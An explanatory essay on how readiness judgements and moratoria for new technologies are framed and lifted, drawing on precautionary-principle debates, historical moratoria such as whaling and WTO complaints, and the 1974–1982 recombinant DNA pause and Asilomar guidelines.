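# How to judge whether a society is ready for a powerful new technology

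## What it means to call a technology premature

A readiness judgement is a verdict that people may use a technology now, or that they should wait until stated conditions hold. Governments, scientific bodies and companies have made such judgements about medicines, power stations, crops, voting machines and, more recently, artificial intelligence. People usually express the negative verdict by calling the technology "premature" or saying that society is "not ready" for it. For example, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that it was "deeply unclear" whether humanity's social and political systems have the maturity to handle powerful AI.

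People who agree that a technology is premature can still want different things. Some mean "not yet", some mean "never", and some mean "not in this form".

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), "not lifted before" two conditions hold. Because the call includes conditions for lifting the prohibition, it means "not yet". The ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, has sought a ban on all testing or deployment of climate engineering, which is deliberate, large-scale intervention to slow climate change. The wording includes no conditions for ending the ban, so it amounts to "never". In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, took a "not in this form" position on ocean fertilisation, which involves adding nutrients such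 as iron to seawater so that plankton grow and take up carbon dioxide. They adopted an amendment that bars the practice except as legitimate scientific research under a national permit.

The last two cases come from *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016), a study of twelve historical moratoria. It describes a moratorium as "intermediate between consent and prohibition". Afterwards the activity may resume, resume under limits, or stay banned for good. In practice the categories overlap. The paper notes that the ETC Group has also described its goal as prohibition "at least until proper governance mechanisms are in place", which again means "not yet". The eighteen proposals it found for a moratorium on climate engineering came from both outright opponents of the technology and cautious supporters, who can call for the same pause while disagreeing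 completely about its purpose.

### The parts of a readiness judgement

A verdict of this kind has five parts:

- a criterion, meaning what has to be true of the technology or of the society that will use it;
- the evidence that bears on the criterion;
- a judge, meaning the person or body that weighs the evidence;
- a decision rule, which fixes how much evidence is enough, who has to supply it, and what happens if it is inconclusive;
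- a lifting condition, meaning what must be true before a suspension ends.

The superintelligence statement shows how much a public call can leave open. It would keep development off until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The evidence would presumably be surveys of researchers and the public, but the statement doesn't specify this. It also doesn't name anyone to judge whether a consensus exists. Requiring both conditions is strict, but "broad" and "strong" have no numbers attached, so two signatories could look at the same polls ten years from now and disagree about whether the conditions had been met.

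In most of the proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, Herzog and Parson found no explicit explanation of what benefit the moratorium would bring or how.

### Hazard, preparedness and consent

Most criteria in these debates are of three types. The hazard criterion is whether the dangers are understood and can be contained; biologists applied it to recombinant DNA in the 1970s. The preparedness criterion is whether institutions, rules and infrastructure can cope with the technology. The consent criterion, prominent in the dispute over heritable genome editing, is whether the people affected accept the use.

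A technology can pass one test and fail another, as civilian nuclear power shows. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reports that the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. It also reports that coal-fired electricity killed an estimated 13,200 Americans in 2010 through respiratory illness. By these figures, American nuclear power does well on hazard, but it has done much worse on consent because it remains sharply controversial and widely feared.

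Chernobyl, in 1986, was partly a failure of preparedness. The reactor's dangerous design was a matter of hazard, but the operators also lacked training and ran the plant recklessly, and the emergency response made things worse. About 35 people died soon afterwards, and the article gives a projection of some 4,000 later deaths from cancer. Better engineering would have helped, as would a better organisation running the same reactor.

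Consent is a separate question from hazard. A frightened public will sometimes accept a technology once it sees the safety record. But people may also object to who made the decision, or to bearing a risk while someone else profits, and safety data do not resolve those objections.

### Collingridge's dilemma

To judge whether a society is ready for a technology, people need to know what the technology will do. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that they tend to learn this too late for it to be useful. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harmful consequences to justify changing it. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

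The two halves of the dilemma have a common cause. Many effects show up only once firms build the technology at scale and people arrange their lives around it. Those same steps create investments, jobs and habits that people will fight to protect. Collingridge called this entrenchment. For example, manufacturers put millions of polluting cars on the road before governments began to require cleaner ones.

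Waiting until we know more does not by itself produce knowledge. If nobody uses or studies a technology during a moratorium, the people judging it may know no more at the end than they did at the start. Herzog and Parson saw a similar problem in climate engineering, where general worries about the technology had slowed research, including research that could have shown what rules it needed.

Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes cost little to correct, rather than relying on better forecasting. He defined "control cost" as the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out wrong. It tends to be low where units are small, lead times are short and several alternatives stay open. His examples of technologies with high control costs included large irrigation schemes, nuclear power and the American space shuttle. He also distrusted expert judges, whom he considered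 too optimistic and too close to the organisations that commissioned them. Genus and Stirling mention the case of Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the dilemma is less disabling than its starkest wording suggests. Industrial democracies have since controlled many technological risks rather well. Regulators do better when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, since even a radically new factory emits chemicals whose behaviour is already understood. They also do better when operators can build precaution into equipment and routine, as in civil aviation, and when the danger lies in research rather than in mass use. They do worse when the technology causes harm in a new way, when the harm depends heavily on how people and governments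 react, or when the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined capability. General-purpose AI fits that last description closely, so success with other technologies offers only limited reassurance about it.

### The precautionary principle

If knowledge comes late, anyone judging whether a society is ready needs a rule for acting without it. The best-known candidate is the precautionary principle, "better safe than sorry", whose versions vary widely in strength.

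The weak version of the precautionary principle appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, they may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one bad excuse for doing nothing but doesn't prescribe a particular action. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* notes that limited principles of this kind also don't require certainty that a technology is safe.

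The strong version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 wrote that the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear that burden. The legal scholar Richard Stewart described a stricter form, under which regulators prohibit any activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless its supporters show that it presents "no appreciable risk".

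The main objection is that waiting has risks too. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak version of the principle as sensible, almost a truism, but argues that the strong version gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Long testing of new drugs protects patients from harmful ones but also delays useful ones. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water may make the local supply so expensive that people dig private wells, where the arsenic can be worse. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook the rest. They feel losses more keenly than forgone gains and tend to assume that nature is benign.

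Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that a burden of proof on safety makes it clear to firms that they must research the risks of what they sell. If products are instead considered "safe until proven otherwise", a firm may have good reason not to look for risks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that proponents are usually expected to prove safety to a certain threshold, not with absolute certainty. This fairly answers the charge that the strong version would halt all progress, but it doesn't fully answer Sunstein's point, because someone still has to set the threshold, and a sensible threshold depends on what would be lost by delaying the technology.

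Even people who agree on the facts and on the need for caution can reach opposite verdicts. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm land animals that drink the water. Suppose the harm to the animals counts as −5 and the death of the lake as −12. Scientists hold three different opinions, and nobody can say how likely each is to be right.

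| | Lake survives only if treated | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

The maximin rule picks the option with the least bad worst outcome, which here means leaving the lake alone. Another rule, minimax regret, measures how far each option falls short of the best result possible under the same opinion. It picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest, which here is treatment. Hansson defends maximin as the truly precautionary choice, while other scholars defend minimax regret. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use maximin only for realistic threats where the probabilities are unknown, the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the gains given up matter little. The last condition is hard to meet for a promising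 medicine, or for any technology whose supporters expect large benefits.

### Two ways of being wrong

A judgment that a technology is ready or premature can be wrong in two ways. It is a false alarm if the technology was called premature but was safe to use, and a missed hazard if the technology was called ready but then did serious harm.

| | Safe to use | Would do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Judged premature | False alarm | Correctly held back |
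| Judged ready | Correctly released | Missed hazard |

The columns refer to the technology as people would have used it at the time. If engineers fix a real fault during a moratorium and the product then proves harmless, the original verdict was not a false alarm.

Thalidomide was a missed hazard. Doctors prescribed it for morning sickness in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and about 10,000 babies were born with missing limbs, according to Gizmodo. False alarms are harder to illustrate because they leave little trace. A child harmed by a drug can be identified, but patients who die because a safe drug came out three years late mostly never learn that it could have saved them.

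With the same evidence, a judge can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Scientists usually guard against asserting a connection that does not exist, because false claims would distort later work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers argue regulators should lean the other way, because wrongly believing a substance is safe can be disastrous. How far to lean depends on how bad each error would be, which differs a good deal between a food colouring and a vaccine in an epidemic.

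### Whose readiness

It is also hard to judge a whole society's readiness because countries are cautious about different risks. Sunstein observes that Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef and genetically modified food, but less cautious about mad cow disease. American law on dangers at work was stricter than Swedish law in the 1960s and 1970s. A decision made in one country may also have no force in another. For example, neither the United States nor Russia belonged to the London Protocol when its members restricted ocean fertilisation.

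Within a country, the gains and dangers of a technology often fall on different people. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable buyers and sellers, while the harms are delayed and spread across everyone. A firm may therefore be ready for a product when its neighbours are not. Groups may also call a technology premature to protect their own interests. Sunstein suggests that European farmers have invoked precaution to hold off American competitors who grow genetically modified crops.

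Collingridge wanted such decisions to involve the people they usually leave out. But Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to work out in advance who counts as affected, or how to give those people real influence against stronger interests. They add that later scholars are still struggling with the same problem.

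## How moratoria are built and how they end

The reason for a moratorium largely determines what could end it. Herzog and Parson compared twelve moratoria that governments or scientists had put into effect since about the mid-twentieth century. Seven came from diplomacy and five from biology and medicine, but Herzog and Parson found it more useful to sort them by purpose than by subject.

| Type | Purpose | Clear cases | Partly of this type |
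|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Time to assess and control a poorly understood danger | Recombinant DNA; experiments that make viruses more dangerous | Dumping radioactive waste at sea; whaling; human cloning; genetically modified crops |
| Principled conflict | A partial victory for people who think the activity wrong in itself | US fetal research | Dumping at sea; whaling; human cloning; Antarctic mining |
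| Bargaining | Restraint while the parties negotiate | Antarctic territorial claims; nuclear tests; oil near the US–Mexican sea boundary; certain patent complaints | Antarctic mining; genetically modified crops |

The cases were chosen from those that had attracted wide debate and a reasonable amount of scholarship. They are therefore useful for studying how moratoria work, but not for estimating how often they succeed.

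### Three purposes

A risk-management moratorium makes sense when an activity may do severe harm, is poorly controlled, and is spreading quickly. One laboratory that stops achieves little if its rivals carry on, so the pause has to be collective. The people who do the work often support it, some because they share the worry about harm and others because they hope to avoid harsher rules from outside.

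A moratorium only provides time, during which someone has to study the dangers and write controls that outsiders trust. Biologists did this for recombinant DNA in 1975, but influenza researchers had not done so when they resumed experiments on modified bird flu in 2013. The US government halted funding for a wider range of such work the following year, after safety lapses at its own laboratories.

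In a principled conflict, the opponents think the activity is wrong whatever its consequences. They would prefer a ban but lack the votes, so they settle for a moratorium and hope to turn it into a ban later. Herzog and Parson expect that insiders will never support such a moratorium, so a government or other outside authority has to impose it. The political contest then continues, because neither research nor compromise would satisfy the opponents. Whether the moratorium counts as a success depends on whose side one takes. Sometimes delay helps everyone by making the quarrel less important, as when scientists found ways to obtain stem cells without embryos, which eased the moral argument over fetal research.

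Bargaining moratoria are for parties that know what they want and expect to gain from a deal, but might wreck it by taking something before they agree. In the 1990s American oil companies were moving into the deep Gulf of Mexico. Mexico's state oil company lacked the technology to follow, and Mexico feared that the American companies would drain shared reservoirs from their side. A treaty in 2000 barred drilling within 1.4 nautical miles of the new boundary for ten years, and the two governments later extended the ban to 2014. That gave them time to agree on joint development, and they ended the moratorium once the agreement was in force. Such a moratorium involves only the bargaining parties. It has to be even-handed enough for all of them to comply and long enough for them to finish negotiating.

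### Which moratoria judge readiness

Only a risk-management moratorium is based on a judgement about readiness. Its supporters believe that people may resume the activity once they understand the danger and can control it, which is a criterion that evidence could satisfy.

A person who objects to killing whales on principle isn't waiting for better data on whale numbers, and the parties to a bargaining moratorium aren't waiting to learn about the activity. American companies knew how to drill in the Gulf, but the two governments needed to settle who would get the oil. The missing rules concerned the division of the oil rather than anyone's ability to drill safely, though one could still call their absence a lack of preparedness.

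Supporters of the other types of moratorium also talk about readiness. People who oppose a technology on principle rarely have enough support by themselves, so they recruit people who worry about its risks. The moratorium often comes with a scientific panel whose findings are unlikely to change the leading opponents' minds.

In 1983 the parties to the London Convention, the treaty that preceded the London Protocol, adopted a voluntary moratorium on dumping low-level radioactive waste at sea until experts could assess the risks. Greenpeace, which had campaigned against dumping, said at the time that the practice also raised political, social and moral issues. The experts reached no conclusion in 1985, so the parties extended the moratorium indefinitely and set up another panel, which found no evidence of significant harm after six years' work. The parties still banned the dumping in 1993,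 with five abstentions and no votes against.

In 1997, an American commission considering human cloning struggled to agree on the ethics, so it justified a moratorium largely by the health risks to a cloned child. Many opponents objected to cloning for other reasons. If cloning becomes safe enough, the official reason for the moratorium will no longer apply, even though those opponents will still object.

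A useful test of any moratorium is whether a favourable scientific report would change anyone's vote.

### Scope

A risk-management moratorium has to cover the dangerous activity without blocking the research needed to lift it. This was fairly easy for recombinant DNA, because the main danger was an escape from the laboratory, and researchers could improve containment without doing the riskiest experiments.

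Deciding where a moratorium should begin is much harder for climate engineering. Small field trials differ from full use only in degree, and it isn't obvious whether to draw the line by area, duration, quantity of material or effect on the climate. Parson and David Keith, a climate engineering researcher, proposed drawing two lines. The moratorium would apply above the high line, and authorised research could proceed below the low one. People would decide how to treat activities between the lines later, as they learned more.

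Definitions can also go out of date. Some laws against human cloning covered only particular techniques, and scientists have since developed others that fall outside them. Other definitions are too broad. A 1998 US Senate bill would have criminalised creating any human embryo with the technique used to clone Dolly the sheep. Medical organisations, drug companies and research groups helped to defeat it because they feared it would stop valuable work.

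A research exemption can become a way around a moratorium. The whaling moratorium permits whaling for research, and Japan killed thousands of whales under that exemption.

### Who is bound

A group can adopt a moratorium on its own work, or an authority can impose one. A voluntary moratorium depends on peer pressure, which works best in a small profession. All the researchers affected by the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 observed it, including some who thought it unnecessary.

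Peer pressure worked less well on the governments that dumped nuclear waste. Britain and Russia kept dumping during the voluntary moratorium. Britain stopped when its seafarers' union refused to handle the waste. In October 1993 Russia dumped hundreds of tons in the Sea of Japan. In response to complaints, its environment minister said that the moratorium was voluntary and that Russia had never joined it.

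Formal rules are not much stronger than voluntary ones if members can opt out. Any member government of the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits, can exempt itself from a decision by objecting within ninety days. Norway objected to the moratorium and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. An authority may also control only part of an activity. US restrictions on embryo research applied only to federal money, so research with state or private funding continued.

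### Ending by date, condition or decision

A moratorium can end on a set date, as the drilling ban in the Gulf of Mexico was supposed to. It can also end when a condition is met. Since 1976, for example, California has made new nuclear power stations wait for an approved way to dispose of their waste. Other moratoria end only when their members decide to lift them.

Some moratoria combine these. The 1991 protocol that suspended mining in Antarctica lets the parties hold a review conference after fifty years. The United States also insisted on a "walk-out" clause. If a party proposes an amendment to allow regulated mining and the amendment does not enter into force within three years, any party may withdraw and start mining two years after that. Environmental groups would have preferred a complete ban, but the clause settles in advance what happens if the parties can't agree.

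Voting rules matter a great deal when ending a moratorium takes a new decision. The International Whaling Commission needs a three-quarters majority to change a catch limit. Opponents of commercial whaling won the moratorium in 1982 by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions, and lifting it would also take three-quarters of the vote. The commission now has 89 member governments, so if all of them voted, 23 could keep the moratorium in place.

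### The board that expired

After the US Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide in 1973, many people feared that scientists would do more research on aborted fetuses. The federal health department suspended funding for research on living embryos and fetuses. In 1974 Congress turned the suspension into a four-month moratorium while a national commission prepared its advice.

The process worked well at first. The department used the commission's advice to write regulations, and lifted the moratorium in 1975. But the regulations required an Ethics Advisory Board to review research proposals, and nobody renewed the board's charter and funding when they expired in 1980. Without the board, researchers could not get federal funding, even though the regulations allowed it. This unofficial moratorium lasted until Congress replaced it with a legal prohibition in 1985.

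Leaving the board without a charter or a budget was enough to stop the research, and nobody had to show that it was dangerous or premature. Herzog and Parson class only this case as a pure principled conflict, because opponents did not base their objections on claims of uncertain risk and nobody asked an expert body to assess such claims.

### Whaling after the science changed

The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* mentions two motives for the whaling moratorium: scientific uncertainty made it hard to agree on catch limits, and members differed over whether whaling was acceptable at all. The legal text, in the Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. It provided for review based on the "best scientific advice" and a comprehensive assessment "by 1990 at the latest". But the review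 clause did not specify how far whale populations had to recover before hunting could resume.

The commission's scientists reported in 1990 that whalers could hunt some stocks sustainably under quotas. The members declined to lift the moratorium until they had new procedures to make sure whalers obeyed the quotas, and the chairman of the scientific committee resigned over the decision. In effect, the members added a preparedness criterion once the evidence on the hazard criterion began to favour whaling.

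Their demand was reasonable, because the commission had ignored its scientists and set limits far too high through the 1960s, and there was good reason to doubt that it would enforce new ones. But discussion of the procedures then stalled, and Herzog and Parson describe opponents as presenting largely ethical objections as concerns about risk. The moratorium no longer served its original scientific purpose for the stocks that could withstand hunting.

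The moratorium on commercial whaling is still in force. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reports that Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution at the commission's meeting in Hobart, Tasmania, to open a path back to commercial whaling. The resolution was dropped on 2 October 2026, the last day of the meeting.

### Twenty-five years of renewals

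The World Trade Organization (WTO) allows members to bring "non-violation complaints", which challenge another member's policy even if it breaks no rule, as long as it takes away a benefit the complaining member could reasonably have expected. When governments negotiated TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on patents and other intellectual property, developing countries feared that others would use such complaints to challenge their price controls on medicines. The negotiators suspended the complaints for five years from 1995 and told a council of members to recommend how they should apply.

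The five years ended without a recommendation. *The TRIPS non-violation moratorium has expired* (Gervais, 2026) lists the extensions that followed, at ministerial conferences from Doha in 2001 to Buenos Aires in 2017 and later through the WTO's General Council. Each said in nearly the same words that the council would continue its examination and that members would not file complaints in the meantime. The United States and Switzerland maintained that the complaints should apply, while a large group of developing countries wanted to exclude them permanently or keep extending the moratorium. Few members supported a proposal to allow them in narrowly defined circumstances. By early 2026, some members were routinely reluctant to engage with the substance, according to South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026).

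The moratorium worked well as a bargaining device for a long time. It stopped a quarrel from sinking the treaty and gave most members much of what they wanted. But it did nothing to answer the question the negotiators had given the council, probably because extending it again was easy and any answer would have meant defeat for one side.

The moratorium ended in March 2026 with that question still unanswered. According to the think tank IISD, it became linked to a separate moratorium on customs duties for digital trade at a conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. The United States wanted to make the digital moratorium permanent, but Brazil and Turkey blocked this, and both lapsed at the end of the month.

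Specialists now disagree about what the lapse means. Gervais thinks members are free to file complaints again, though such complaints would be very hard to win. Munoz Tellez and Syam (2026), in *Pending the Moratorium*, argue that the complaints do not become available automatically, because the treaty requires the council to examine their scope first. A sentence in the original treaty could have settled this. The General Council has not yet done so, and its two-day meeting in October 2026 produced no concrete decisions, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

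### Should a moratorium have a fixed term?

In 2019, after a Chinese scientist created the first gene-edited babies, a group of scientists and ethicists called for a global moratorium on heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA that children pass on. They suggested that it last five years. A more recent call was for ten.

The main argument for giving a moratorium an end date is that it forces a review. Without one, a prohibition can stay in place for decades because nobody has a reason to reopen it. An end date also gives researchers and the public a set period to do the work the moratorium is supposed to make possible. *A case against a moratorium on germline gene editing* (Schaefer, 2019) accepts that one could read the proposal as a call to revisit existing bans after five years and perhaps repeal them.

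But Schaefer, a biomedical ethicist, considered a fixed term crude and arbitrary. Almost nobody thought gene editing was ready for clinical trials in 2019, but nobody could be sure it would still be unready five years later. More flexible regulation could respond to changes in the science and in public opinion. Schaefer also expected confusion, because more than 30 countries already prohibited the practice with no time limit, and a five-year moratorium might suggest that their bans would expire too.

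For climate engineering, Herzog and Parson suggest a moratorium with an initial term of perhaps ten years and an option to renew. That would give early research time to make significant progress, while a shorter term could rush governments into bad decisions.

The historical cases offer some support to both sides. The whaling deadline produced a scientific assessment, and the dumping moratorium got its first assessment in 1985, but neither assessment settled the matter. The WTO deadline passed without a recommendation. Deadlines seem to help most when a body has a specific question to answer, as the American commission on fetal research did in 1974.

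Much of Schaefer's objection also doesn't apply if the moratorium sets a date for a review instead of expiring automatically. Scheduling a review in five years doesn't require assuming that the technology will be ready by then, and nothing prevents an earlier review if the evidence changes quickly.

A moratorium's default determines what applies before the review, and after it if the evidence is inconclusive. Françoise Baylis, a bioethicist who signed the 2019 call, compares two official positions in The Hastings Center's *Why Avoid the “M-Word” in Human Genome Editing?*. An international summit in 2015 declared that clinical use would be irresponsible "unless and until" certain conditions held. A 2017 report from the US National Academies treated trials as permissible if certain conditions were met. Even if the conditions were identical, the two defaults could lead to opposite decisions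 when the evidence was incomplete.

This choice remains even if people avoid the word "moratorium". Baylis notes that four signatories of the 2015 statement supported a temporary prohibition but objected to calling it a moratorium. One of them, the biologist David Baltimore, associated the word with very firm rules.

### A checklist for lifting conditions

A usable lifting condition should specify:

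- **Measure:** what people will observe or count, such as the size of a whale stock or how often gene editing alters the wrong piece of DNA.
- **Threshold:** what result is good enough, and how certain it has to be.
- **Assessor:** who decides whether the result meets the threshold, who pays for the work, and who takes over if that body ceases to exist.
- **Review date:** when the assessor must report, and what would justify an earlier review.
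- **Default:** whether the activity stays suspended or resumes if the date passes without a decision.

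## Whether the dangers are understood and can be contained

A moratorium based on the hazard criterion could reasonably end once people understand the danger or once they can contain it. In July 1974 eleven American biologists wrote a condition for lifting a moratorium that allowed for either, and there is an unusually full record of how the criterion was then applied.

### The letter of July 1974

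Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA from different organisms and joining them. By 1974 they could put frog DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copied it along with its own.

Concern about recombinant DNA began with an experiment planned by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. He wanted to splice bacterial genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz discussed the plan at a workshop in June 1971, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at the workshop, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) summarises the call as a warning that *E. coli* lives in the human gut and that SV40 makes human cells in culture look like tumour cells. Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later, other biologists asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and Berg chaired the committee that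 replied.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) replied with a public letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make new toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee asked scientists to think carefully before joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but did not ask them to stop.

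The letter contains two versions of the condition for ending the pause. In the first, scientists would wait until they had "better evaluated" the hazards or had developed "adequate methods" for preventing the molecules from spreading. In the second, at the end of the letter, they would wait until there had been "attempts" to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution of the outstanding questions".

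Good containment would satisfy the first version even if no one understood the danger any better. The second requires some evaluation of the hazard, though the attempt can fail. Neither version sets a threshold, so a reader in 1974 could not have worked out what result would end the pause. The committee did propose a process, asking the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, to set up an advisory committee and calling for an international meeting early the next year. It also admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

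### Matching containment to risk

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Their problem was that the experiments that could show whether the work was dangerous might themselves be dangerous.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, with stronger containment required for experiments that were estimated to be riskier.

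| Level | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazards accurately and expect them to be minimal | Lab coats; no eating or smoking; prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism, but no sign that they will spread differently, cause more disease or resist treatment | No pipetting by mouth; restricted access; safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
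| Moderate | A real chance of creating something that causes disease or ecological disruption | Gloves; air pressure that keeps microbes in; bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | The disease or disruption could be severe | Air locks; showers on leaving; treated air and waste; rigorously tested bacteria that cannot grow elsewhere |

Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature counted as minimal risk. DNA from mammals, and especially from primates, went into the moderate level because it might contain hidden viruses that could infect people. DNA from cold-blooded animals could usually go one level lower.

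The weakened bacteria were the most original part of the scheme. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, led a session on designing microbes that would die if they escaped. A bacterium that cannot survive outside the laboratory is a safeguard even when someone uses an airlock or cabinet carelessly. The organisers thought such organisms could make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude". They insisted that researchers test the organisms before relying on them, but they allowed laboratories to relax some physical precautions as the biological ones improved.

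Scientists were still not to clone DNA from highly dangerous microbes or DNA containing toxin genes. They were also not to grow more than ten litres of any culture whose recombinant DNA could make a harmful product.

On the last morning Brenner proposed a vote on a statement: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." The great majority agreed. Berg then put the whole provisional statement to a vote, and only four or five people opposed it, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter. Cohen objected that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen. The next day the new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

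Containment measures allowed the pause to end after seven months. The organisers acknowledged that the hazards had so far been "extremely difficult" to evaluate.

### How the rules loosened

NIH issued formal guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. Donald Fredrickson, its director at the time, thought they clearly needed revision within six months, but they stayed practically unchanged for two and a half years while the science advanced. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he blames NIH itself for part of the delay, because it had issued the guidelines without a procedure for changing them.

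The molecular biologists who wrote the rules had also consulted too few experts on infection. Those experts knew that *E. coli* K-12, the weak strain most laboratories used, was unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. Scientists reviewed the old and new evidence together at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, and most of the field then dismissed that particular danger.

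Some of this evidence had been available at Asilomar. Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, two British bacteriologists, had presented experiments there suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass its added genes to other gut bacteria. Anderson also asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled germs capable of causing epidemics, and they admitted to having too little experience. But the conference moved too fast for participants to absorb what he and Smith presented. Part of the overestimate therefore came from who attended and how little time they had, and a longer moratorium would not necessarily have fixed either problem.

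Opponents also resisted measuring the hazard. In May 1977 they went to court to block a risk assessment by the NIH scientists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, who planned to put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and see whether the bacteria infected mice. The government won the case in March 1978. The experiment went ahead in a maximum-security laboratory, and mice that were fed the bacteria did not catch the virus.

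The revised guidelines took effect in January 1979. They exempted many experiments and, crucially, included a procedure for further changes. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, lists what came next:

- **January 1980:** NIH lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, which about 80% of all studies used. Many researchers now had to notify only a local committee.
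- **November 1980:** NIH lowered the requirements for other host organisms too.
- **July 1981:** NIH exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts altogether.
- **April 1982:** NIH reissued the rules. They remained mandatory for institutions with NIH money, and some experiments still needed approval in advance.

Before that last step, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code. The advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory.

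Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar view in 1981. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics*, the office found the early fears of creating dangerous microbes and letting them escape largely ill-founded, but thought work on disease-causing organisms still needed strict controls.

### Prudence or overreaction?

Admirers of Asilomar believe that scientists noticed a possible danger in their own work, stopped, and found a safe way to continue. Fredrickson calls the beginnings "honorable", though he thinks others exploited them afterwards. He also argues that nobody should judge the conference by the disasters that didn't happen or the medicines the technique later produced, because the participants didn't know about either.

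That is a fair rule for judging a decision. It doesn't excuse overlooking evidence that someone presented at the meeting.

Henry Miller, a physician who founded the biotechnology office of the US Food and Drug Administration, takes the opposite view. In *Germline Gene Therapy* (2016), he accuses the organisers of exaggerating the risks and causing a "lengthy, damaging research moratorium". He quotes Watson, who by 1978 was calling the episode "senseless hysteria". Miller, who worked in an NIH laboratory at the time, agreed.

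The moratorium itself was short, but Miller has a good case that the guidelines obstructed research for years. His more lasting complaint is that regulators focused on a technique instead of the danger of each experiment. This is only half true of Asilomar, where the organisers did grade experiments by risk. But any experiment that used recombinant DNA had to be graded, however harmless the organism, and Miller says that agencies in the United States and abroad still use the technique to decide what to review.

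Other critics, including Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), argue that the conference considered little besides accidental escape from a laboratory. The organisers explicitly excluded biological weapons and ethics from the agenda. They hardly considered long-term effects on wildlife, and did not consider patents or the effects on farmers at all. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

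The summary statement warned that serious problems might arise when industry, medicine and agriculture used the technique on a large scale, and the ten-litre limit addressed the same concern. The statement also called for research on how engineered organisms survive in nature before anyone attempted such uses. Jasanoff and her colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the difference between laboratory and industrial scale never came up. Still, the participants left the deliberate release of engineered organisms for later, and it became the main subject of the fight over genetically modified crops.

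The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA did not ban its use in developing weapons, which was a serious omission. In June 1982 the NIH advisory committee decided against adding a ban, reasoning that a 1972 treaty already covered it. The Soviet Union had signed that treaty but was secretly running a large weapons programme that used genetic engineering. NIH guidelines could not have stopped that programme, but the case shows how little laboratory containment does to protect against people who intend harm.

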